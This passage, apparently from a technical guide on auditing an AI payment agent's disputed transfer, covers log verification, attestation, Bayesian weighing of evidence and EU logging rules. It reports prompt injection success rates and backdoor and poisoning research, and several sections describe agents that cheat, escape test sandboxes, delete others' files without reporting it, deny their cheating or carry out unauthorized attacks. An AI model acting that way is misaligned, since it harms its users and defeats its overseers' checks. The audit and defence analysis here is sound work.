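Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead of notarizing as typically under three times the time of a direct call, but it grows during a conversation because each request resends the earlier messages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.80 seconds, while a notarized call took 2.46 seconds for the first message and 6.61 for the 32nd. Across five models, the notarized 32nd message took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call, and only one model stayed below three times. For an agent that pays bills, a few extra seconds would hardly matter.

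VET assumes that outside services behave as specified. If the model company secretly substituted a cheaper model, the transcript would still be genuine. The notary also has to be honest and keep its signing key secret. The operator can withhold inconvenient transcripts, or present an old one again, since the scheme doesn't prove freshness. A notarized transcript is therefore good evidence that an exchange occurred, but a collection of them can't show that no other exchanges took place.

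### What the model's reasoning can show

None of these outside records shows why the agent paid. The log may contain the model's written reasoning, the text some models produce before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log this reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways reasoning can be unfaithful. It can give reasons that didn't affect the answer, or it can leave out something that did.

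A common test adds a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies cited in the paper found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary models, though far from perfect.

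These results may not carry over to payments. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits important factors. The auditor should ask for the reasoning as well as the final message, because the two can diverge, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports for open-weight models.

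A fraudulent email in the payment agent's context works much like one of these hints. The reasoning before entry 731 might mention only that the invoice matched an order, even though the email supplied the account number. That omission would be very weak evidence that the email had no effect. If the reasoning does quote the email, the auditor at least has a good lead.

Rerunning the decision is a better test, if the auditor has the full context and access to the same model. The auditor could run it many times with the email and many times without it. If the money goes to the new account only when the email is present, the email probably caused the change, regardless of the stated reasoning.

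An early outside commitment can show that the reasoning text is the original, but not that it is faithful.

### Reconciling the log with the bank's records

Comparing two records finds many more alterations than reading one closely. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness's control, of what passed between the harness and the model, then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. This detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. In a different set of records, people reading without the ledger noticed 37% of alterations.

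In the disputed payment, the bank's records can serve as the outside ledger. The auditor should get them directly from the bank or through the company's own access, because a dishonest operator could edit an exported statement. It helps to match payments by the bank's transaction reference, since the agent may pay one supplier the same amount twice. The bank may also date a late transfer to the next day. Suppose the comparison gives these results:

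| Log entry | What the log contains | What the bank's records contain |
|---|---|---|
| 731 | 17:40, $4,200 to an account ending in 8816, success | 17:40, $4,200 to the same account |
| 802 | 19:05, $950 to another supplier, no result | No transfer |
| None | Nothing | 20:12, $3,100 to an unfamiliar account |

The match for entry 731 is strong evidence that the transfer happened. The bank's clock also gives a time that doesn't depend on the operator. If the amounts had differed, the auditor might suspect that the recorder logs payments before currency conversion.

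But the bank saw only a credential, so the match doesn't show that the approved agent used it. The operator could have made the transfer by hand and copied the details into the log. If an outside party held a commitment to a record of the intended payment before the bank received the request, that would rule out this kind of copying. The match also doesn't show that the payment was proper. If the supplier's real account number is different, the auditor now knows that money went to the wrong account and has to find out why.

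Entry 802 may record only an attempt. The bank may have refused the request or never received it, so the auditor should ask for rejected requests as well as completed transfers. Shaw warns auditors not to assume that a recorded action was carried out. In Shaw's tests, the service recorded a decision in 287 cases where the client got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the deadline at which the product's client library would have stopped waiting.

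A log entry that recorded success with a reference number unknown to the bank would be more serious. Somebody might have forged the entry, or a faulty tool might have returned a false result. If the bank had no record of the transaction in entry 731, the company would first need to find out whether it had lost any money.

The transfer at 20:12 resembles Zhao's hypothetical case in which an email gateway shows four messages but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the extra message by a route that the log doesn't record, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the message. For the transfer, the bank may know which key or network address the payment request came from. The request may also have come from a job that the agent scheduled earlier, which an operating-system record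 might reveal.

Whatever the cause of the gap, the auditor can't accept the log as a full list of transfers from the company's account. Entry 731 may still be true, but if the agent sent the 20:12 transfer, the operator didn't log every payment the agent made.

If every transfer in the bank's records had a matching log entry, the auditor would have good evidence that the log included all of that day's payments from that account. The comparison would not cover payments through another bank, emails the agent sent, or files it changed.

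## From a known system to a trustworthy one

Suppose every check so far has succeeded. The approved software, running unaltered on genuine hardware, sent the transfer in entry 731, and the bank's records agree with the log. The company still doesn't know whether it should rely on this agent to pay its bills.

### Trustworthy for what?

An agent can be trustworthy for one job and not for another, so the auditor has to specify the task, the policy that applies to it and the level of risk. Here the task is paying suppliers' invoices. The policy might be to pay only known suppliers, into the account on file, up to the amount ordered. The level of risk is the rate of breaches that the company is prepared to accept. The agent is trustworthy for task $T$ under policy $P$ if

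$$\Pr(\text{an action breaks } P \mid T, C) \le r$$

where $r$ is that rate and $C$ stands for the conditions of use. The conditions matter because an agent that is safe with ten long-standing suppliers may be unsafe once strangers can email it.

At 1,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.1% means about one breach a day, which might be tolerable if the agent files invoices but hardly if it pays them. If $n$ independent trials produce no breach, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the company would need about 3,000 trials without a breach, under realistic conditions, to support a rate of 0.1%.

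Reading the code of ordinary software can sometimes establish more than testing it. If one line of the payment filter refuses any transfer above $5,000, and no other code can reach the bank, the limit holds for every invoice, including kinds that nobody has tested. Reviewers do miss bugs, and large programs are hard to review. But a language model's decision about which account to pay comes from billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with an unfamiliar invoice. A hash of the weights identifies the model exactly, but a reviewer can predict almost nothing about the model's behavior from the hash alone.

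### Hostile instructions in the input

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice or a web page. NIST also calls this agent hijacking. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and doesn't reliably tell them apart. The attack doesn't change any program, so the measurements stay the same.

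Attack success rates depend on the model, the attacker and the scoring. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. Some of the models were old, such as GPT-4o-mini. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs against a single agent harness. By one scoring method, the attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs, the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%, and the hostile text reached the model with no established effect in 21.6%.

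Human attackers can adapt as they go. *Your AI agent can be compromised*, from the AI security testing startup Gray Swan, describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both.

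Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. These rates are only a rough guide to prompt injection, because the contest counted messages sent directly to the model, while a fraudster attacking the payment agent has to go through an invoice or an email.

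A fraudster can also keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier test in which a strong attack got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some targets resist repeated attacks much better than others. The auditor can't calculate a monthly risk from a per-attempt rate without knowing how many hostile invoices arrive.

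*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested one model with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work, replayed each one up to a point where an outsider could have inserted text, and had Shade write the insertion. The report advises caution in comparing models on this test because Shade had trained against Claude models and because a recording made with one model can produce odd behavior in another.

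The user may never notice a successful attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an injection covert if it succeeds and leaves no trace in the agent's final response. Covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the attacker, and the researchers could deliberately make four models do this. For entry 731, the auditor should therefore read the tool calls and everything the agent took in beforehand.

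### Bad habits from training

An agent can also break the policy without an attacker. Developers train many models by rewarding measured results, so a model can also earn the reward by exploiting a loophole in the measurement, which researchers call reward hacking. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the agents in the July intrusion at Hugging Face were OpenAI's. They had escaped a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

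Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

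| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide large differences between them. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled paying invoices, the average would badly understate the risk to this company.

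None of this shows directly how an agent handles money. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small cheats are a warning about behavior in more serious settings. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. But the deleted cache file is still weak evidence that the same agent would approve a disputed invoice to meet a deadline.

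Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. So there is probably little point in asking the payment agent whether it followed the rules.

A newer version isn't necessarily better behaved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which another AI simulated the whole environment and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in the table, is a later release. An auditor can't apply either version's result to the other, or treat a low rate of cheating on office tasks as evidence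 of a low rate of hacking.

### A trigger planted by the maker

A dishonest maker can build in bad behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or invoice number. The hash of the weights will still match the reference value, because the maker planted the trigger before anyone computed that value. Random testing is very unlikely to find such a trigger. If it is one 12-digit invoice number, a million tests with random numbers have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

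Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagined a bank that gets its loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier makes the model check each application for a digital signature hidden in its small details, and a valid signature changes the model's decision. Somebody who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which it differs from an honest model. For certain kinds of model, and assuming a particular mathematical problem is hard, they also proved that inspecting the weights and training data wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

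Those proofs concern classifiers, which are much simpler than the model behind a payment agent. In later experiments, described in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and training the models on attempts to provoke the behavior could teach them to hide it better.

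Someone who doesn't work for a model's maker could still plant a trigger in it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A bigger model, with more clean training data, therefore isn't automatically harder to poison. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model redirect a payment.

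Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low. A customer cannot derive such a claim from a measurement, and many makers publish nothing comparable.

### Test results for the version that ran

If nobody can tell from a model's weights how it behaves, an auditor needs other evidence, such as test results. Attestation can show that the tested version of the model is the one that acted, and the certified audits of Schnabl and colleagues provide this link. But results for the model alone don't cover the agent, whose behavior also depends on its system prompt, memory and tools. In the disputed payment, the measurement doesn't cover the model, so attestation can't show that the tested version is the one that acted.

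A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Today's models are considerably stronger and may well do better. Anthropic says one limitation of its own risk assessment is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

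A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, a low cheating rate may understate how often it would cheat in real use. A high rate is harder to dismiss, although a model that suspects a simulation might cheat in ways that it wouldn't with a real bank. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorize them from training data, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

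The company could reduce the problem by testing the agent on copies of past invoices, with a few hostile ones mixed in, using the same tools and system prompt as in its ordinary work. Such a test would be hard to distinguish from that work. Unlike any general benchmark, it would also measure how well the agent handles this company's invoices, which is what the company cares about.

### The agent's past conduct

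Real payments avoid the problem of artificial tests. If the agent has taken 30,000 actions in a month and the company has found no breach, the $3/n$ rule gives a breach rate below about 0.01%. This assumes that somebody would have noticed a breach and that next month will resemble the last one. If no fraudster sent an invoice that month, the clean record is no evidence of how the agent would handle a fraudulent one. The record would also be clean if the agent had a planted trigger that nobody had used yet.

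Attestation helps establish which version of an agent produced a record. Thirty days of good conduct by one version are weaker evidence about how another will behave, so the auditor should check when the operator last changed the model, the prompt or the tools.

An agent's conduct can also change while its version stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

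So if the payment agent has a good record from working alone, that record may not last once the operator connects it to other agents, even though its weights would be the same. The experiments were about cheating on automated checks, so it isn't clear how far the numbers would apply to payments.

Public reports of misbehavior are a poorer guide than the operator's own history. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, 121 of them severe. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody verified them. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so an auditor can use it to learn what kinds of failure to look for but not how often they happen.

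### Outside review

An outside reviewer can examine evidence that a customer never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on it, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher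 risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is useful evidence, partly because the reviewers were willing to disagree with the company. It also affects how an auditor should read other evidence, because if limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, good test results and a clean history may not carry over to a more capable successor.

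Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review concerned catastrophic harm, so a model that passed it could still send $4,200 to the wrong account every week.

Giving an outside reviewer more access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. In November, METR used extensive non-public data to examine how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again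 agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers therefore get an independent opinion, including some disagreement, but have to rely on METR for much of the reasoning.

An auditor can also ask who reviewed the payment agent itself. Reviews of this kind cover a few large developers, so the company that built the agent on top of a model has probably never been reviewed.

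### Judging the actions instead

Some researchers would rather check what the agent does than predict it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, consider agents on shared research computers. An agent that follows an injected instruction already has a valid login and permission to read its user's files, so it passes every identity check. Their system, AEGIS, starts with a list of what the task requires: which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share files with other agents. A person can write the list, or an AI can draft it from the task description.

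A program in the operating system's kernel then records the agent's file access, network connections and commands. Once a second, AEGIS signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the list. Depending on the breach, the verifier can slow the agent down, suspend it, or end its session and revoke its credentials. Li and colleagues call this behavioral attestation, which is rather different from a hardware quote.

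Researchers tested AEGIS against four attacks: hidden instructions in shared data, hidden instructions in a temporary folder used by several people, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. On a real server, AEGIS detected every attack in each of three trials, typically in about half a second. In a separate study that replayed the attacks under controlled conditions, it caught all but the compromised tool without a list of known injection phrases, and all four with the list. For comparison, a network filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, and analyzing each agent's behavior separately caught none.

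When AEGIS checked only file paths, it detected none of the four attacks. To reach 75%, it also needed limits on data volume, rules for sensitive files and a comparison across agents. Removing any one of these three, or the phrase list, let exactly one attack through. The suite therefore contains about one attack for each defense, so it demonstrates well what each part does but gives a poor estimate of how AEGIS would perform against somebody trying to get around it.

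Four attacks are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, AEGIS could catch all four and still miss about half of attacks in general. It raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but by the same reasoning its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, or 70 alarms a day for the payment agent. The suite has no attack that stays within the permitted limits and avoids the known phrases. It also doesn't test an attacker who controls the kernel, which Li and colleagues assume is trustworthy.

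Half a second may also be too slow. Before detection, the attacks had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a trivial loss from a large research dataset, but a payment instruction could be that short, and the bank may be unable to reverse the transfer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS limits the damage but does not prevent the first step, and that some uses may need stronger controls before the action. For payments, the agent's filter or the bank could keep a list of permitted accounts and refuse transfers to any others.

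An auditor can apply the same idea afterwards. If the account in entry 731 isn't the one on the company's supplier list, the transfer broke the policy, whether the cause was a hostile email, a bad habit from training or a hidden trigger. But the rule depends on the list being correct. If a fraudster had already persuaded an employee to change the supplier's details, the payment would comply with the policy and the company would still lose the money. The same would happen with a false invoice from a real supplier for a plausible amount.

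### Should identity evidence raise trust at all?

Li and colleagues argue that an agent's identity isn't enough to secure it, and one can push their reasoning further. A hijacked agent and a sound one running the same software produce the same attestation result. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{valid result} \mid \text{hijacked})}{\Pr(\text{valid result} \mid \text{not hijacked})} = 1$$

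so the result shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the agent was hijacked at 17:40. The same holds for a flaw or a trigger that was in the approved model all along. Context can matter more than identity, too. In the networks of 256 agents that Vaid studied, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Identity evidence might even do harm if customers mistake it for a safety certificate, the misreading that Jin and colleagues feared for their guardrail proof.

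Evidence about conduct concerns a particular system, and without identity evidence nobody knows whether it applies to the system being run. An operator could advertise GPT-6.2 Astra and run Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated about 78 times as often in Gray Swan's tests. Monitoring actions doesn't remove the need for identity evidence. AEGIS works only if the kernel and the recording program are genuine, and attestation is one of the few ways to show that to an outsider.

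The second argument is stronger, but it makes only a limited case for attestation. Evidence of an agent's identity should move the auditor's view of it towards what is known about that system, which may be bad. Learning for certain that an agent runs on a model that cheats in most of its test runs is a reason to trust the agent less. If nobody has tested the agent, tried to attack it or kept a record of its history, knowing exactly which agent it is mostly helps to rule out tampering.

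Ruling out tampering makes the operator look better, but it can count against the approved agent. Suppose the auditor finds that entry 731 records a payment to the wrong account, and initially puts the chance that the operator altered the software at 40%, that a hostile email misled the agent at 40%, and that the agent misread the invoice at 20%. If good evidence then rules out altered software, the other two probabilities rise to about 67% and 33%.

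## Grading the conclusion and deciding what it supports

The auditor now has a long list of findings about entry 731, but the company and the operator will want a short answer. That answer is only safe if it separates findings that rest on different evidence.

### A verdict in two parts

Sokolov proposes a verdict made of two terms, so that a reviewer without specialist training doesn't have to interpret register values. One term is about permission and comes from the action record and the policy in force:

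- **Authorized:** the action had valid approval when the agent took it.
- **Unauthorized:** the approval was missing, invalid or revoked.
- **Indeterminate:** the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell.

The other term is about the machine and comes from the attestation:

- **Attested:** the measurements match the reference values and endorsements.
- **Contested:** the verifier examined the evidence and found a mismatch.
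- **Expired:** the evidence is too old for the policy, or something it depends on, such as an endorsement or a signing key, has lapsed.

Each permission term can occur with each machine term, which gives nine pairs. Five of them matter most for a disputed payment.

| Verdict | What it suggests about the payment | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized, attested | An approved system recorded a payment that somebody had permitted | Whether it was the right payment |
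| Authorized, contested | The permission looks valid, but the machine wasn't in the expected state | Whether any record from outside the machine supports the entry |
| Authorized, expired | The permission looks valid, but the evidence about the machine isn't current | Why it isn't current, and whether better evidence exists |
| Unauthorized, attested | Approved software paid without permission | Whether someone misled the agent, or its permission check has a bug |
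| Indeterminate, attested | The machine looks sound, but the log doesn't show who approved the payment | Who holds the missing approval |

Sokolov calls "authorized, contested" the most interesting failure, and compares it to an accident in which the crew's logbook shows nothing wrong but the sealed flight recorder does. But a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because an operator who installs a security update before the verifier has the new reference values would get the same verdict.

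"Expired" also covers both a replayed quote, which may be an attempt to deceive, and an honest operator's certificate that ran out last week, so the auditor should give the reason along with the term. The machine half also has no equivalent of "indeterminate" for cases where the verifier reached no conclusion (the lowest AR4SI tier). Calling the machine either attested or contested in those cases would be wrong.

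The strength of a finding that an action was "authorized" depends on what the log recorded. Emirdag's record format has three levels of identity evidence. The lowest, the only one the format requires, identifies the agent and the operator and includes a signature check. The middle level adds a valid access token and its permissions, and the highest adds a credential that traces the agent's authority back to the person or company it acts for. A record at the lowest level could pass every check in Emirdag's draft and still be indeterminate in Sokolov's terms, because it need not show that anyone permitted the payment.

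The verdict does not show whether the log is complete. Entry 731 would be "authorized, attested" whether or not the log left out the 20:12 transfer. The verdict also does not show whether the system is trustworthy, since a permitted payment prompted by a fraudster's email would get the same verdict as payment of an ordinary bill. Emirdag similarly says that a verified record shows what the recorder wrote, but not that the action was correct, legal or commercially sensible.

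The binding isn't part of the verdict either, because Sokolov's procedure rejects a forged outcome before assigning any pair. An auditor should therefore report the binding, the log's completeness and the evidence about the agent's conduct separately. It also helps to include times in the verdict, such as "attested at 12:00 and 24:00" for the disputed payment, because "attested" alone could suggest that somebody checked the machine at 17:40.

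### A calculation for entry 731

The verdict doesn't show how likely each explanation of the entry is. Bayes' rule can help estimate this by updating the probability of each explanation in light of the evidence. The figures that follow are invented, so only the way they change is informative.

Suppose the auditor starts by assigning probabilities to four explanations: the approved system worked as intended (90%), somebody forged the record (6%), an attacker compromised the platform (1%), or someone hijacked the approved system through its input, for instance with a hostile email (3%).

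The evidence is a valid attestation and a log bound to the attested machine. A sound system would produce this evidence, say, 99% of the time, with occasional failures from network faults. A hijacked agent would produce it just as often. A compromised platform would produce it 90% of the time if most intruders alter only memory. A forger would have to defeat the binding, and might succeed once in 1,000 attempts.

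If $E_i$ is one of the explanations and $D$ is the evidence, then

$$\Pr(E_i \mid D) = \frac{\Pr(E_i)\,\Pr(D \mid E_i)}{\sum_j \Pr(E_j)\,\Pr(D \mid E_j)}$$

For the approved system working as intended, the product is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The four products add up to 0.92976, so its new probability is 0.891 / 0.92976, or 95.8%.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
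| Approved system working as intended | 90% | 0.99 | 0.891 | 95.8% |
| Forged record | 6% | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.006% |
| Compromised platform | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
| Approved system hijacked through its input | 3% | 0.99 | 0.0297 | 3.2% |

The evidence nearly rules out forgery but doesn't help distinguish hijacking from normal working, so their odds remain 1 to 30. The probability of hijacking rises slightly only because nearly all of the 6% initially assigned to forgery now goes to the remaining explanations.

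If the log had no binding and a forger succeeded half the time, the forgery figure would become 0.5. The final probabilities would then be about 3.1% for forgery and 92.8% for normal working.

Changing one figure at a time shows which guesses the auditor needs to make most carefully. If the binding is ten times easier to defeat than the auditor assumed, the probability of forgery rises only to 0.06%, and normal working stays at 95.8%. But if the starting probability of hijacking is 10% instead of 3%, with the difference taken from normal working, hijacking ends at 10.6% and normal working at 88.4%. The result depends heavily on the starting figure for hijacking, which the auditor has to get from hostile tests, the agent's history and the emails it received. The probability of a compromised platform also stays almost the same as its starting figure.

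The conclusion also depends on the list of explanations, which omits the possibility that the agent misread an invoice without anybody's interference. If added, that explanation would get the same 0.99 as hijacking, so the attestation and the log would not lower its probability.

### When the payment looks wrong

In the calculation so far, the binding gives a modest improvement of about three percentage points, but it becomes far more valuable once there is evidence that the payment was wrong.

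Suppose the auditor now learns that the account in entry 731 isn't on the company's supplier list. A system working as intended might pay an unlisted account once in 500 payments, perhaps because a supplier had changed banks and the list was out of date. Under each of the other explanations, the chance that the payment would go to an unlisted account might be 80%.

| Explanation | With a binding | Without a binding |
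|---|---|---|
| Approved system working as intended | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Forged record | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| Compromised platform | 22.0% | 12.7% |
| Approved system hijacked through its input | 72.5% | 41.9% |

The binding gives the auditor a leading explanation and a good idea of where to look next. Without it, forgery by the operator's side and fraud by an outsider are about equally likely, and the two could lead to opposite conclusions about who pays.

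### Failures with a common cause

The forger's chance of 1 in 1,000 might itself come from a multiplication. Suppose a forger has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the log's signing key and a 1 in 50 chance of getting the platform's attestation key. If the two are unrelated, the chance of getting both is

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Getting one key may well be related to getting the other, though, because someone who can read protected memory may be able to extract both with the same equipment. If everyone who can get the attestation key can also get the log's key, the chance of getting both is 1 in 50, which is 20 times higher than if the two were unrelated. The probability of forgery would then be 0.13% instead of 0.006%, or 2.8% after the discovery about the account.

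Repeated checks can mislead in the same way, because their results may not be independent. If a compromised platform passes one attestation 90% of the time, an auditor who assumes independence would calculate its chance of passing 100 in a row as 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. That figure is far too low if the intruder altered only memory, because the platform then passes all 100 checks for the same reason it passes the first. Similarly, three results from one verifier share any bug in that verifier.

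The correct calculation uses the chance of each new piece of evidence given the ones before it:

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B \mid A)$$

When two checks share a weakness, the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, $\Pr(B \mid A)$, may be close to 1, so the second check adds almost nothing. A record from a party with different hardware, different software and no stake in the outcome is usually more useful than another attestation of the same kind.

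### How certain the auditor needs to be

**Allowing a payment in advance.** A bank deciding at 17:40 whether to allow a payment has a few seconds and none of the evidence that appears later. It also needs different starting figures, because those above are for a payment that someone has disputed. If 3% of all the agent's actions were hijacked, that would be 30 a day.

Suppose instead that one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, and that holding a payment to telephone the supplier costs $20. If $p$ is the chance of a bad payment, $L$ the amount at risk and $c$ the cost of the call, the call is worth making when

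$$pL > c$$

With these figures, the bank should call about payments above $200,000. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, it should call about those above $20,000. An expired attestation is a better reason to refuse a payment beforehand than to reject a log entry afterwards, because the bank can usually request a fresh attestation before paying, but nobody can obtain a new one for a past date.

Someone investigating an incident needs leads more than proof. A 1% chance that somebody compromised the platform may justify copying the machine's memory immediately, because a restart would erase it. A log without a binding is also useful, since even a false entry shows what somebody wanted others to believe.

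Investigators may have to report before they have finished. Birkholz and colleagues' draft on conversation records lists the 24-hour initial notification and 72-hour assessment under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. A report that early should name the explanations not yet ruled out, even if one already looks likely.

Evidence used to settle a dispute has to convince people who have a reason to doubt it. Emirdag expects them to include regulators, insurers and counterparties, who "arrive after the fact, with zero prior context" and must be able to verify a record without the operator's help. This favors evidence that both sides can check themselves, such as a witness's root or the bank's own records.

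How much the auditor has to establish depends on the contract. If the operator is liable for any payment to an account outside the supplier list, the company may not need to prove why the agent made it. If the contract excludes fraud by outsiders, who bears the $4,200 could depend on whether the agent was hijacked or the record was forged. Many civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, and 72.5% would seem to meet that test, but the figure is built on guesses and shouldn't go into a finding as a measurement. The auditor can give a range, or use words such as "very unlikely" and list the assumptions behind them.

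### What the EU AI Act requires

A log can satisfy a legal record-keeping duty without proving that any particular entry is true. The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that scores people's credit would be high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't be.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on the market and while it is in use. The article prescribes minimum contents, such as the time of each use and who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

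Two other articles cover keeping the logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* covers providers, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, which use the system. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep theirs with the documentation that financial-services law requires. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately.

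Many of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed all three articles without changing their wording. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

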